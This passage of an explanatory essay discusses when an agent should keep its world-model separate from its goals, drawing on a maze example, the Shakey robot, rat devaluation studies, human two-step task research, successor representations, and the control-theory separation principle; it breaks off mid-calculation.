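# When an AI agent should keep its model of the world separate from its goals

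## What a separate world-model is and what it costs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a delivery robot. For a psychologist, a rat in a maze is also an agent. To do well, an agent needs a goal and knowledge of how its environment behaves. One design stores the knowledge and the goal separately and uses a procedure to work out an action from both. The stored knowledge is a *world-model*, an approximation of how the environment behaves that can predict the results of actions. The alternative is a single learned rule that leads straight from observations to actions, with knowledge and goal mixed together.

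The idea predates the computers that now run it. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives before acting. By a model he meant any physical system whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it calculates the water level by adding up oscillations as the tide does. Craik argued for models on economic grounds. Shipbuilders, for example, tested a model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because this cost less than testing at sea. He also recognized that a model differs from the thing it imitates and must at some point fail to match it.

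### The parts of an agent

A small maze is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It is a ten-by-ten grid of 100 squares, and an agent on any square can try to move north, east, south or west. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is.

The *state* is the square the agent stands on. The *transition function*, usually written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. This maze involves no chance, so each move from a given square leads to a single next square with probability 1. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after each move, and it expresses the goal. For example, a reward of −1 for every move until the agent reaches square 100 makes the shortest route the best one. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the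 probability of action a given the goal g and the history h of everything the agent has observed and done. History matters for a robot whose camera shows only part of a room, but the maze agent can ignore it because it always sees the number of its square.

A *planner* is a procedure that uses a world-model and a goal to choose actions. In the maze, the world-model can be a table of where each move leads. The planner lists the squares one move from the present one, then the squares one move from those, and so on until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. The goal doesn't appear in the table, so this world-model is *separable*, meaning that someone can use, correct or replace it without changing the goal or the planner.

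The term has other uses. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Her company, World Labs, works on systems that learn how objects move and how scenes look, including from angles no camera has captured. Other firms use the term for video generators, simulators that train robots, or game worlds that change as the player walks through them. The sense relevant to goals is closer to that of Yann LeCun, another researcher in the article, who means something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, traces that sense to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the world-model was an additional module beside the controller. A simulator that takes actions as input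 can fill this role if a planner can consult it, but a video generator that takes no actions cannot.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that an agent "has a world-model" may mean only that it behaves as if it had one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that an observer can legitimately speak of an agent's beliefs and goals even when the agent handles no symbolic data structures. But behaviour is weak evidence of what is inside an agent. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that crediting such a program with a model of the game seems unhelpful.

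A stronger claim is that the agent contains the information of a world-model, so that someone with access to its internals could recover it. Li et al. give an exact criterion for this, but it doesn't capture the full sense of "world-model" because it covers only the present state of the world and leaves out the results of actions.

Li and colleagues test whether a simple function, usually a linear one, can map the activity in a middle layer of a neural network to a simplified state of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, that state might be its position on a floor plan. They also require that the same kind of function fail on the raw input, since otherwise the network has learned only what was already plain in the data.

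A network can also encode information without using it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes evidence about a network's behaviour, evidence about what it encodes, and evidence that it uses what it encodes. Researchers get the third kind by changing the encoded information and observing the output. If they change a story character's encoded belief about where to look from a blue cupboard to a green one, and the model then answers that he will look in the green one, the encoding probably helps cause the answer.

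Even if an agent's world-model causally affects what it does, the model may not be a separate part of the agent. The same internal activity might carry both a fact and a preference, so that changing one disturbs the other. The knowledge might instead be scattered. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes current language-model agents as having pieces of a world-model spread across prompts, model weights, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

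### Three tests

Whether an agent's world-model is separate from its goals depends on what someone can do to the agent, so testing for separation means trying those things. These tests apply to a rat or a game-playing program as well as to the maze example.

- *Change the goal.* Move the goal from square 100 to square 12. The planner runs again on the same table. An agent with only a policy for square 100 has to learn again, and Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, gives this as the main reason for separating the dynamics of an environment from the task. A pass needs careful reading, because an agent that takes the goal as an input and has trained on many goals can also switch between them, with no separate model anywhere.
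- *Correct one fact.* Close the door between squares 37 and 38. Two entries in the transition table change, one for each direction, and every later plan takes the closed door into account. In a set of policy tables, the wrong moves lie scattered over many squares and many goals, and the tables hold no record of which routes used the door.
- *Read the beliefs out.* Find out whether the agent takes that door to be open. The transition table has an entry for it. A policy that moves north from square 37 fits a closed door, but it also fits an open door on a longer route.

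Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how researchers at Harvard and MIT tested a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A consistent street map would have let it route around the closures.

### The price of the table

A separate world-model can let an agent reuse one body of knowledge for many goals, correct that knowledge in one place, and plan for situations it has never met. We can use the maze to estimate roughly what these benefits require.

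With 100 squares and four moves, the transition table has 400 entries. Each entry records one of 100 squares, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the table takes about 2,660 bits. A policy for one fixed goal records one of four moves for each square, at 2 bits each, so it takes 200 bits. For a single goal, the policy is about 13 times smaller than the table. But each additional goal adds another 200 bits of policy, while the divided agent needs only the number of the new goal square. Thirteen policies take 2,600 bits and fourteen take 2,800, so the world-model is smaller when there are 14 or more goals. Policies for all 100 possible goals would take 20,000 bits.

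When the agent acts, though, the policy has the advantage because it needs only one lookup per move. A search looks up four entries for every square it reaches, so a distant goal can require hundreds of lookups before the agent takes a step. The agent can save the route and follow it, and once it has saved enough routes, it has a policy. Computing answers in advance like this is called *amortisation*. Planning can also go wrong in ways that are harder to count. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports hesitation and over-analysis in agents with access to a world-model.

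Compression would change all of these figures. If the agent's program already assumes a ten-by-ten grid, the model only needs to record whether each of the 180 boundaries between neighbouring squares is open. That takes 180 bits, less than a single policy table. The policies can be compressed too. In a maze without loops, moving the goal to the next square changes the entries for only two squares, so the agent doesn't need to store 100 full tables. The figure of 14 goals therefore applies only to this example and this encoding.

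New situations are a bigger problem for policy tables. If any of the 180 boundaries might be open or shut on a given day, there are 2¹⁸⁰ possible mazes, about 10⁵⁴, and no agent can store a table for each. An agent with a world-model can record the day's boundaries and search for a route. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) considers the objection that an agent could look up a stored action for every input, and concludes that choosing well across a wide range of circumstances requires, in effect, an internal world-model. The number of possible mazes supports this conclusion for large families of mazes, although a 20,000-bit lookup table is enough for one fixed maze.

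An agent may never need some of what its model stores. If it visits only 20 of the squares, 320 of the 400 entries go unused. Zhu notes that a model need only reproduce the properties relevant to its purpose. But relevance depends on the goal, so a designer who trims the model to fit today's goals loses some freedom to change them later.

Errors in the world-model can also lead to bad plans. If one entry wrongly shows a door as open, a planner searching for short routes will tend to choose a route through it, because the false opening looks like a shortcut. The same error affects planning for every goal beyond the door. Errors accumulate along a route, too. If each prediction independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 50-step plan has only about a 60% chance of being right throughout.

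### Shakey and the robots without a map

Engineers were arguing about the drawbacks of a separate world-model long before neural networks learned world-models. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute in California ran Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and touch sensors that pushed boxes around a few specially prepared rooms. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the original reports. A single shared data structure held the robot's model as statements in logic, 170 of them for a setting of seven rooms. The planner, STRIPS, received goals as separate formulas. In one worked example, the robot is in room R1, a box is next door in R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS tries to prove from the model that the goal already holds. When that fails, it looks for an action that would supply the missing statement and finds pushing the box through the door. The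 robot must be in R2 to do this, so STRIPS adds an earlier step in which the robot goes through the door.

Shakey passes all three tests. Giving it a new goal meant giving it a new formula. From a keyboard, an experimenter could use the command FETCH to list the objects in a room, or REPLACE to record that a closed door was now open. Correcting a statement required an extra mechanism, because other statements might depend on the old one. The builders tagged each derived statement with the basic facts it depended on, and the system deleted the statement if a check found any of those facts missing.

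Brooks wrote that Shakey and two similar robots ran "excruciatingly slowly", even in simplified and mostly static surroundings. Planning took relatively little of the computation. Much of the time went on perception and on building the model, work that the maze example leaves out because its table is supplied in advance. Brooks and his group at MIT built robots with no central model, in which sensing drove simple behaviours directly. Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying, "The world is its own best model". In 1991 he argued against the *complete* internal model, which he thought impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review, quotes his later remark that critics often attacked him for advocating no representation at all.

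Some of the slowness came from the hardware. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, recall that the main memory of the robot's first computer was smaller than the cache of most laptops. But a stored model can go out of date even on a faster machine. Brooks's robots had an advantage here, because a robot that senses a door directly has no old belief about it to correct, though it also has no information about a door two rooms away. Shakey's builders kept the stored model and added a program called PLANEX. After each action, PLANEX checked whether the rest of the plan could still work, and it could repeat a step, skip one or send the problem back to STRIPS.

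Brooks also argued that most of what people do each day is routine and involves little problem-solving or planning. If so, a policy could handle most of an agent's day with one lookup per move, and the model would justify its overhead on the occasions when a goal or a fact changes.

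## Rats and people: when actions follow beliefs about outcomes

A rat pressing a lever for food looks much the same whether it presses out of routine or because it expects the food and wants it. Psychologists call the routine kind of control *model-free*, meaning that the animal relies on a learned policy or learned values without predicting what the action will bring. Under *model-based* control, the animal chooses by predicting results. To tell which kind is at work, experimenters use a version of the goal-changing test. They change how much the rat wants the food without teaching it anything new about the lever, then watch what it does.

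### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in a second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats ate sucrose pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, they ate fewer pellets. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it now produced nothing. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to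 the earned food pressed less than the controls.

The control group matters because illness might make a rat generally sluggish. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong.

Withholding the food during the test matters even more. If pressing still delivered pellets, a rat with no expectations could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. *Stimulus control of habits* reports rats that behaved this way. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the others while none came, and pressed less only when the pellets returned.

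In the unrewarded test, the rat has never experienced a press followed by food it dislikes. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now unpleasant. Dickinson's definition of goal-directed control requires the animal to represent both that the action causes the outcome and how much that outcome is worth to it now. In everyday terms, these are a belief and a desire. If past rewards had only strengthened a link from the sight of the box to the movement of pressing, the new aversion would not affect that link, and the rat would press as before. Psychologists therefore treat unchanged pressing as the mark of a habit.

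The desire doesn't always update by itself. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which rats pressed for sucrose in a single session and were then made ill once. Those rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test and could discover that they now disliked it. In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without the extra taste. To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill straight after the session, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In the next day's test, the rats that had been ill at once performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as much. In a further experiment, tasting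 the sucrose again reduced the first action as well. It seems that a change in the food fairly directly affects the action closest to it, while earlier actions depend on a stored value that the rat has to revise by tasting.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews what turns such an action into a habit. When the lever is available throughout long sessions, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough. But rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone still pressed less after the food was devalued, even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, so repetition alone doesn't make a habit. About half the tones in that procedure brought no food, and when the experimenters arranged for every tone to bring some, habits did form. Bouton's explanation is that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the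 result is predictable. This explanation is incomplete, because when the cue was a lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not the food was predictable.

Bouton also found that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can bring goal-directed pressing back. The rats apparently still knew what the lever does while that knowledge wasn't influencing their pressing. So an animal that fails a devaluation test may still have the belief, even though the belief isn't guiding its action at the time.

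A successful test also doesn't mean that beliefs guide every press. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes, points out that in Dickinson's 1985 account of the work, devaluation reduced the pressing but didn't end it. Dickinson attributed the remaining presses to habit. An incomplete aversion could also explain them, but if Dickinson is right, beliefs and habit both influenced presses of the same lever in the same session.

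### A choice in two steps

A devaluation test works only once per animal, because the rat then knows that the lever no longer delivers food. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that poses a similar problem on every trial. Seventeen people each made 201 pairs of choices. They first chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters. Each option led to one of two coloured screens 70% of the time (a *common* transition) and to the other 30% of the time (a *rare* one). On the coloured screen they chose between two more options, and this second choice either won money or didn't. The chances of winning for the four second-stage options drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning, but the 70/30 rule never changed.

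Trials in which a rare transition ends in a win help distinguish model-free learners from planners. Suppose the left option usually leads to yellow and the right option to green. Someone chooses left, lands on green by chance, and wins. A model-free learner credits the left option, because choosing it ended in a reward. A planner learns that green can lead to a reward, and so favors the right option, which usually leads there.

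Some illustrative numbers make this exact. A *Q-value* is the total future reward an agent expects from taking a given action in a given state. Say the best choice on either screen had an estimated 0.5 chance of winning before this trial, and the win raises the estimate for green to 0.6. The planner's Q-values are then:

- left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

So a planner becomes less likely to repeat the left choice after winning with it, and a model-free learner becomes more likely to.

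Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Fourteen of the 17 people tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win. Ten took account of whether the transition had been common or rare, and seven of those ten did both. When the researchers fitted a formula that blends the two sets of Q-values, the median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the planned ones.

Daw and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. They expected to find only model-free values reflected in the ventral striatum, a region whose activity follows the gap between expected and received reward. Instead, the signal there reflected both model-free and model-based values, in a mix that matched each person's choices. They took this as evidence against a separate model-free system. The result is a reason not to assume that two strategies in behaviour must correspond to two parts of the brain.

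The 61% figure may also be too high. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare simulated agents that always planned but misunderstood the task. One agent, for example, believed that a certain first-stage symbol lowered the chance of a prize. Under the usual analysis, these agents looked like a blend of planning and habit. Feher da Silva and Hare also found that many human participants misunderstood the task, and that choices became mostly model-based when people received fuller instructions. The devaluation experiments don't have this weakness, since an animal with any idea that the lever brings the spoiled food has a reason to press less.

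### When planning is worth the effort

Planning in the task gains little, even for someone who understands it perfectly. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players with eleven blends of model-free and model-based control, from wholly model-free to wholly model-based, on 1,000 sets of drifting rewards. They also varied how fast the players learned and how randomly they chose. Across the whole range, more planning brought almost no extra reward.

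They traced this to five features of the design:

- The chances of winning stay between 25% and 75%, and any two options differ by only about a sixth on average.
- The chances drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up.
- Rare transitions send 30% of well-planned first choices to the wrong screen.
- Each screen offers two options, so both screens usually have a fairly good one.
- A single win or loss says little about the chance behind it.

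A rough calculation shows that the first choice has little effect on the chance of winning. Choosing the better first option instead of the worse one raises the chance of reaching the better screen from 30% to 70%. If the best options on the two screens differ by 1/6 in their chance of winning, the better first choice adds 0.4 × 1/6, or about 7 percentage points, to the chance of winning. A model-free learner already makes that choice much of the time, so the planner's advantage is only a fraction of this.

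Kool and colleagues then built a version in which planning does earn more points. Each first choice always leads to the same destination, there is no second choice, and the rewards change faster and over a wider range. Without rare transitions, they needed another way to detect planning, so they used two starting screens whose options lead to the same pair of destinations. A planner who finds a good destination from one screen will also head for it from the other, whereas a model-free learner has to learn each screen separately. People relied more on planning in this version than in the original, although no one told them to.

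The same three researchers varied the stakes in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). Before each trial, a cue showed participants whether their points would count once or five times. In the version of the task where planning earns more points, people planned more when the stakes were high. In the original task, where it doesn't, higher stakes made no difference to how much they planned. The results fit better with the idea that people weigh the effort of planning against its likely reward, and use easier methods when planning brings no extra points. If high stakes simply made people think harder, planning should have increased in both tasks.

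### Storing future visits

There are cheaper methods that are more flexible than habit. One is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. An agent that uses it stores, for each state, how often it can expect to visit every other state from there. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

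The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 whenever the agent is in state s′ at time t and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts visits. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. The agent stores the reward R of each state separately. To find the value of a state s, it multiplies the expected visits to each state s′ by the reward there and adds up the results: V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′). Since the agent already has the expected visits, it can evaluate a state without searching through routes.

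Take three rooms in a row, A, B and C, where the agent always walks from A to B to C and the walk ends there. Only C has food, worth 10. With no discounting, the table of expected visits is:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of A is 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. If the food in C goes bad and is worth 0, the agent changes one number in its reward list, and the value of A immediately drops to 0, even though the agent hasn't been back to A.

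Suppose instead that the food is still good but someone locks the door between B and C. The agent discovers this when it starts a walk in B. It corrects the row for B, which now shows no visits to C, and the value of B falls to 0. But the row for A still shows one visit to C, so the agent still values A at 10. Learning from a step changes only the row of the room the agent has just left, so the row for A stays wrong until the agent walks from A to B again or rehearses that step from memory. An agent with a table of transitions would have changed only the entry for the step from B to C, and its next plan from A would have been correct.

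The successor representation therefore fails the test of correcting one fact but passes the goal-changing test, with one limitation. Its counts are based on how the agent moved before, so they can lead to poor choices if a new goal calls for a new route.

This weakens the conclusions we can draw from the rats. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* points out that an agent with a successor representation should respond at once when an outcome loses its value, provided the sequence leading to it is well practised. A rat that stops pressing for spoiled food has some stored link between pressing and that food, but it might have no model of the steps in between.

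Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people for this pattern in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the procedure. Participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second picture onwards. In one condition the two rewards were swapped, and in the other the two final pictures were swapped along with their rewards. Finally, participants chose which opening picture they would rather start from.

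After either change, the other opening picture was the better choice, but participants had not seen the opening pictures since the change. A planner should switch in both conditions, a model-free learner in neither, and an agent with a successor representation only when the rewards had swapped. People adjusted better to swapped rewards than to swapped pictures, though they did adjust somewhat to the pictures. Most likely, they mix stored predictions with some planning. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Momennejad and colleagues' description of the result as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

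### Why evolution might favour beliefs

If habits take little computation and stored predictions cover many of the remaining cases, it isn't obvious why any animal should have evolved beliefs. The philosopher Kim Sterelny offered an answer in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Some animals have internal states that track a feature of the world without being tied to one response. Sterelny called these *decoupled representations* and thought they were the forerunners of belief. They are useful when an animal can do many things with the same information, and when other animals hide or mislead, so that no single cue is reliable.

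Armin Schulz developed the point about economy in *Efficient Cognition* (2018). An animal that reacts directly to what it perceives needs a link from every relevant cue to every relevant action. For example, a rabbit might detect a fox by 20 cues, such as smells, tracks and alarm calls, and have 10 behaviours that should change when a fox is near. It would need 20 × 10 = 200 direct links. If all the cues instead feed one internal state that stands for "fox nearby", and that state feeds all the behaviours, the rabbit needs only 20 + 10 = 30 links. A newly learned cue then needs one link instead of ten. With only one behaviour to control, the shared state saves nothing (21 links against 20), much as a single goal didn't justify the transition table in the maze. Schulz accepts that deciding this way takes time and attention, and claims only that it is sometimes more efficient.

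Wayne Christensen (2010) argued in *The Decoupled Representation Theory of the Evolution of Cognition* that Sterelny's definition is far too broad, because almost every multicellular animal has decoupled representations by that definition, so they can't be what makes a state belief-like. For instance, a hormone that rises as the days get longer tracks the season and can alter feeding, fur and courtship, yet few people would call it a belief about the season.

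The objection seems right about the counting argument. Going from 200 links to 30 explains why an animal would have a shared internal state, but that state could still trigger the rabbit's ten behaviours automatically, whatever the rabbit wanted. Adams and Dickinson's rats went further by combining what they knew about the lever with a new dislike of the food. Schulz also argues that representations make it easier to adjust when circumstances change. Without them, an animal whose needs shift from hour to hour would have to relearn its links each time. The size of this benefit depends on the environment. Kool and colleagues' simulations show that even in a changing world, planning can bring almost no benefit if the changes are slow and the options are nearly as good as each other.

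## Control theory: estimating the state before choosing the action

The maze agent always sees the number of its square, but a warehouse robot has noisy sensors and must estimate its position before it can use a map to choose a route. For one well-studied class of problems, control theorists proved that the best possible agent can estimate the state without regard to its goal and then choose an action from the estimate. This result is called the *separation principle*. In such problems, a robot can estimate its position the same way whether it wants to reach a charger or stay clear of a staircase.

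### A cart on a track

This class of problems is called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian*, or LQG. In a simple version, a controller tries to keep a cart near a mark on a straight track. Let xₜ be the cart's distance from the mark at time t, uₜ the push the controller gives it, and yₜ the sensor reading.

- Linear dynamics: xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + wₜ, where w is a random disturbance.
- Sensor: yₜ = c·xₜ + vₜ, where v is the sensor's error.
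- Quadratic cost: the expected sum of q·xₜ² + r·uₜ² over all time steps.

The disturbances and sensor errors are independent of each other and follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. The numbers q and r express the goal by setting how heavily to penalize missing the target and using effort, respectively. In a system with many variables, all these coefficients become matrices.

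Of all the rules the controller could base on its readings so far, the best is uₜ = −Kₜ·x̂ₜ, where x̂ₜ is the mean of the cart's possible positions given those readings. Kₜ is the gain the controller would use if the cart's position could be measured exactly. Treating the estimate as the true position in this way is called *certainty equivalence*. As *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) points out, the controller needs only the mean, so it can ignore how uncertain the estimate is.

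The estimate comes from a *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter uses the model to predict the state, then moves the prediction towards the new reading. Suppose the controller's estimate is 0 with variance 4, and a sensor with error variance 1 gives a reading of 5 (with c = 1):

- weight on the reading = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8
- new estimate = 0 + 0.8 × (5 − 0) = 4
- new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

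The estimate ends up close to the reading because the sensor is more reliable than the earlier guess.

Suppose the controller has one push left, which adds u to the position (a = b = 1), and a disturbance with variance 0.2 follows. The cost is the square of the final position plus r·u². Its expected value is (4 + u)² + 0.8 + 0.2 + r·u², which is smallest at u = −4/(1 + r). With r = 1, the gain is 0.5 and the push is −2. The table shows what happens when one part of the problem changes.

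| Change | Estimate | Gain K | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Effort costs three times as much (r = 3) | 4 | 0.25 | −1 |
| The target moves from 0 to 10 | 4 | 0.5 | +3 |
| The sensor is worse (error variance 4) | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| The cart runs away from the mark (a = 2) | 4 | 1 | −4 |

Changing the goal doesn't change the estimate. When more than one step remains, the designer computes the gains backwards from the last step. If pₜ₊₁ is the cost per unit of squared error from the next step onwards, then Kₜ = a·b·pₜ₊₁ / (r + b²·pₜ₊₁). Sensor noise doesn't appear in this formula, so changing the sensor doesn't change the gains.

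The control gain depends on the dynamics and the cost, while the filter's gain depends on the dynamics, the sensor and the uncertainties (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). If someone learns that the cart runs away from the mark, both gains need recalculating. An agent passes the test of correcting one fact if it keeps the coefficients and can redo the calculation, but not if it stores only the two finished gains. So the separation principle separates estimation from control, which isn't quite the same as separating a world-model from a goal.

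### Why the estimate is enough

Lee's proof starts by rewriting the expected cost as a constant plus a weighted sum of terms (u + K·x)². Each term measures how far the push u is from the one a controller would choose if it knew the true position x. Given the readings, x equals the estimate x̂ plus an error that averages zero, so each term averages (u + K·x̂)² plus K² times the variance of the error. Choosing u = −K·x̂ makes the first part zero.

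This leaves the variance, and the proof works only because no push can change it. In the example, the variance is 0.8 after the reading and 1.0 after the disturbance, whether the controller pushes by −2 or by −200, because the size of the push is known and the filter accounts for it exactly.

Earlier proofs of the separation principle sometimes mishandled the fact that sensor readings depend on past actions, which in turn depend on earlier readings. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) calls results of this kind "far from obvious" and criticizes early treatments for overlooking that a nonlinear control rule can make the signals non-Gaussian.

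### When a best guess is not enough

A *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP, drops the linear, Gaussian and quadratic assumptions. It has a transition function p(s′ | s, a), a reward, and a probability p(o | s′, a) for each observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent's *belief state* b consists of the probabilities it assigns to the possible present states. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

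b′(s′) = p(o | s′, a) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / p(o | b, a)

The sum uses the transition function to predict the new state from the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The Kalman filter does the same calculation for LQG problems, where the belief is always a bell curve defined by its mean and variance.

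For example, a delivery robot can take a short route through a door or a long way round. The short route takes 10 moves if the door is open, and 40 if the door is locked and the robot has to turn back. The long route always takes 20. If the robot gives probability p to the door being open, the short route takes 40 − 30p moves on average, so it is better only when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.6, the robot's best guess is that the door is open, but the long route is shorter on average (20 moves against 22). At p = 0.95, its best guess is the same, but the short route is much shorter on average (11.5 moves against 20).

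Now add a lamp that the robot can check by going two moves out of its way. The lamp is green 90% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is locked. For a robot at p = 0.6:

- The chance of green is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.
- After green, p rises to 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87, and the robot takes the short route.
- Otherwise, p falls to 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16, and it takes the long route.

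This plan takes 18.2 moves on average, including the two extra moves, so checking the lamp is worthwhile. Checking isn't worthwhile for a robot at p = 0.95, because p stays above 2/3 even if the lamp isn't green. An agent that remembered only its best guess, "open", couldn't tell which of these situations it was in.

The belief state is enough for optimal action because it contains everything in the history that helps predict future observations and rewards. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan gives the same probabilities of later observations and rewards after either one. The same plan is therefore best in both cases, and the agent can forget which history occurred. This requires the state to include everything relevant. If the lamp might be faulty, for instance, the belief has to cover the lamp as well as the door.

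An agent can therefore plan as if its belief were an ordinary state that it sees completely. This is *belief-state planning*. The best achievable value from a belief b satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ p(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and b′ is the belief after observing o.

The belief update still contains no reward. Suppose the long route crosses a showroom, and the owner now counts each crossing as 15 extra moves. At p = 0.6, the robot should now head straight for the door, which averages 22 moves against 35 with the extra moves included, although its belief about the door hasn't changed. It will visit different places and so learn different things, but it will update its beliefs by the same rule.

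The section *Agents Modeling the World* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* considers a stricter separation, in which the agent finds the single best model of the world and then acts on it. It concludes that most control problems don't allow this, and that an agent should consider multiple models. The robot at p = 0.6 does this when it weighs the open door against the locked one.

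### Deriving beliefs and desires

Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action, which he applied to rats, assumes beliefs and desires. The separation principle offers a way to derive them from a problem that mentions neither. The problem is to find the rule from histories to actions that earns the most reward on average. The theorem guarantees that some optimal rule has two parts. A filter turns the history into probabilities without using the reward, and a planner turns those probabilities into an action. We can then treat the filter's output as beliefs and locate desires in the planner, since the reward enters only there.

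But other optimal rules may have no such parts. The controller in the cart example multiplies the reading by 0.8 to get an estimate, then multiplies the estimate by −0.5 to get a push. A controller that multiplies the reading by −0.4 would always produce the same push as the first, but it would have no estimate to read out. No one could recover the original two numbers from −0.4 alone, because 0.5 and −0.8, which would suit a worse sensor and a lower penalty on effort, have the same product. If the penalty on effort changed, −0.4 alone wouldn't be enough to find the new rule.

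The theorem therefore shows that an optimal agent can have separate beliefs, but it does not show that a trained agent will. Training that rewards only behaviour does not directly favour either of these controllers. Researchers have found belief-like structure in language models and proved that some agents need belief-like memory, but neither result follows from the separation principle.

The optimal agent may not need its full belief. With the original costs and no lamp, the delivery robot can choose the best route knowing only whether p is above 2/3.

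The derivation of desires is even weaker, because the reward is part of the problem from the start. The theorem can explain why an agent's desires can be separate from its beliefs, but not why it has any desires. The planner also contains more than desires. In the cart example, its gain depends on how the cart moves as well as on the reward, so a gain of 1 could mean that effort isn't penalized (r = 0), or that effort is penalized and the cart drifts away from the mark on its own.

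### Actions that change what the agent knows

Checking the lamp improves the robot's next decision, even though it doesn't open the door. Many actions both move the world towards a goal and change what the agent will know. Control theorists call this the *dual effect*, and LQG problems don't have it. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of problems with a dual effect to Feldbaum's work on "dual control" in 1960. It credits Bar-Shalom and Tse with showing in 1974 that the classical separation principle fails when actions have this effect.

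Sattar and colleagues give the example of a sensor that measures an electric current by the heat it produces. The heat is proportional to the current times the applied voltage, and the voltage is the controller's action. If its estimate of the current is zero, a certainty-equivalent controller applies no voltage. The sensor then returns only noise, so the estimate stays at zero and the voltage does too. In an unstable system, the true state meanwhile grows exponentially.

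A small calculation shows how much this can cost. Let x have mean 0 and variance 4. The controller chooses a push u, which costs u², and gets a reading y = u·x + v, where v has variance 1. The push adds u to x, and there is no disturbance. The controller then makes a second push for free and pays the square of the final position. The second push can cancel everything except the remaining uncertainty about x, whose variance is 1/(¼ + u²). The expected total cost is therefore

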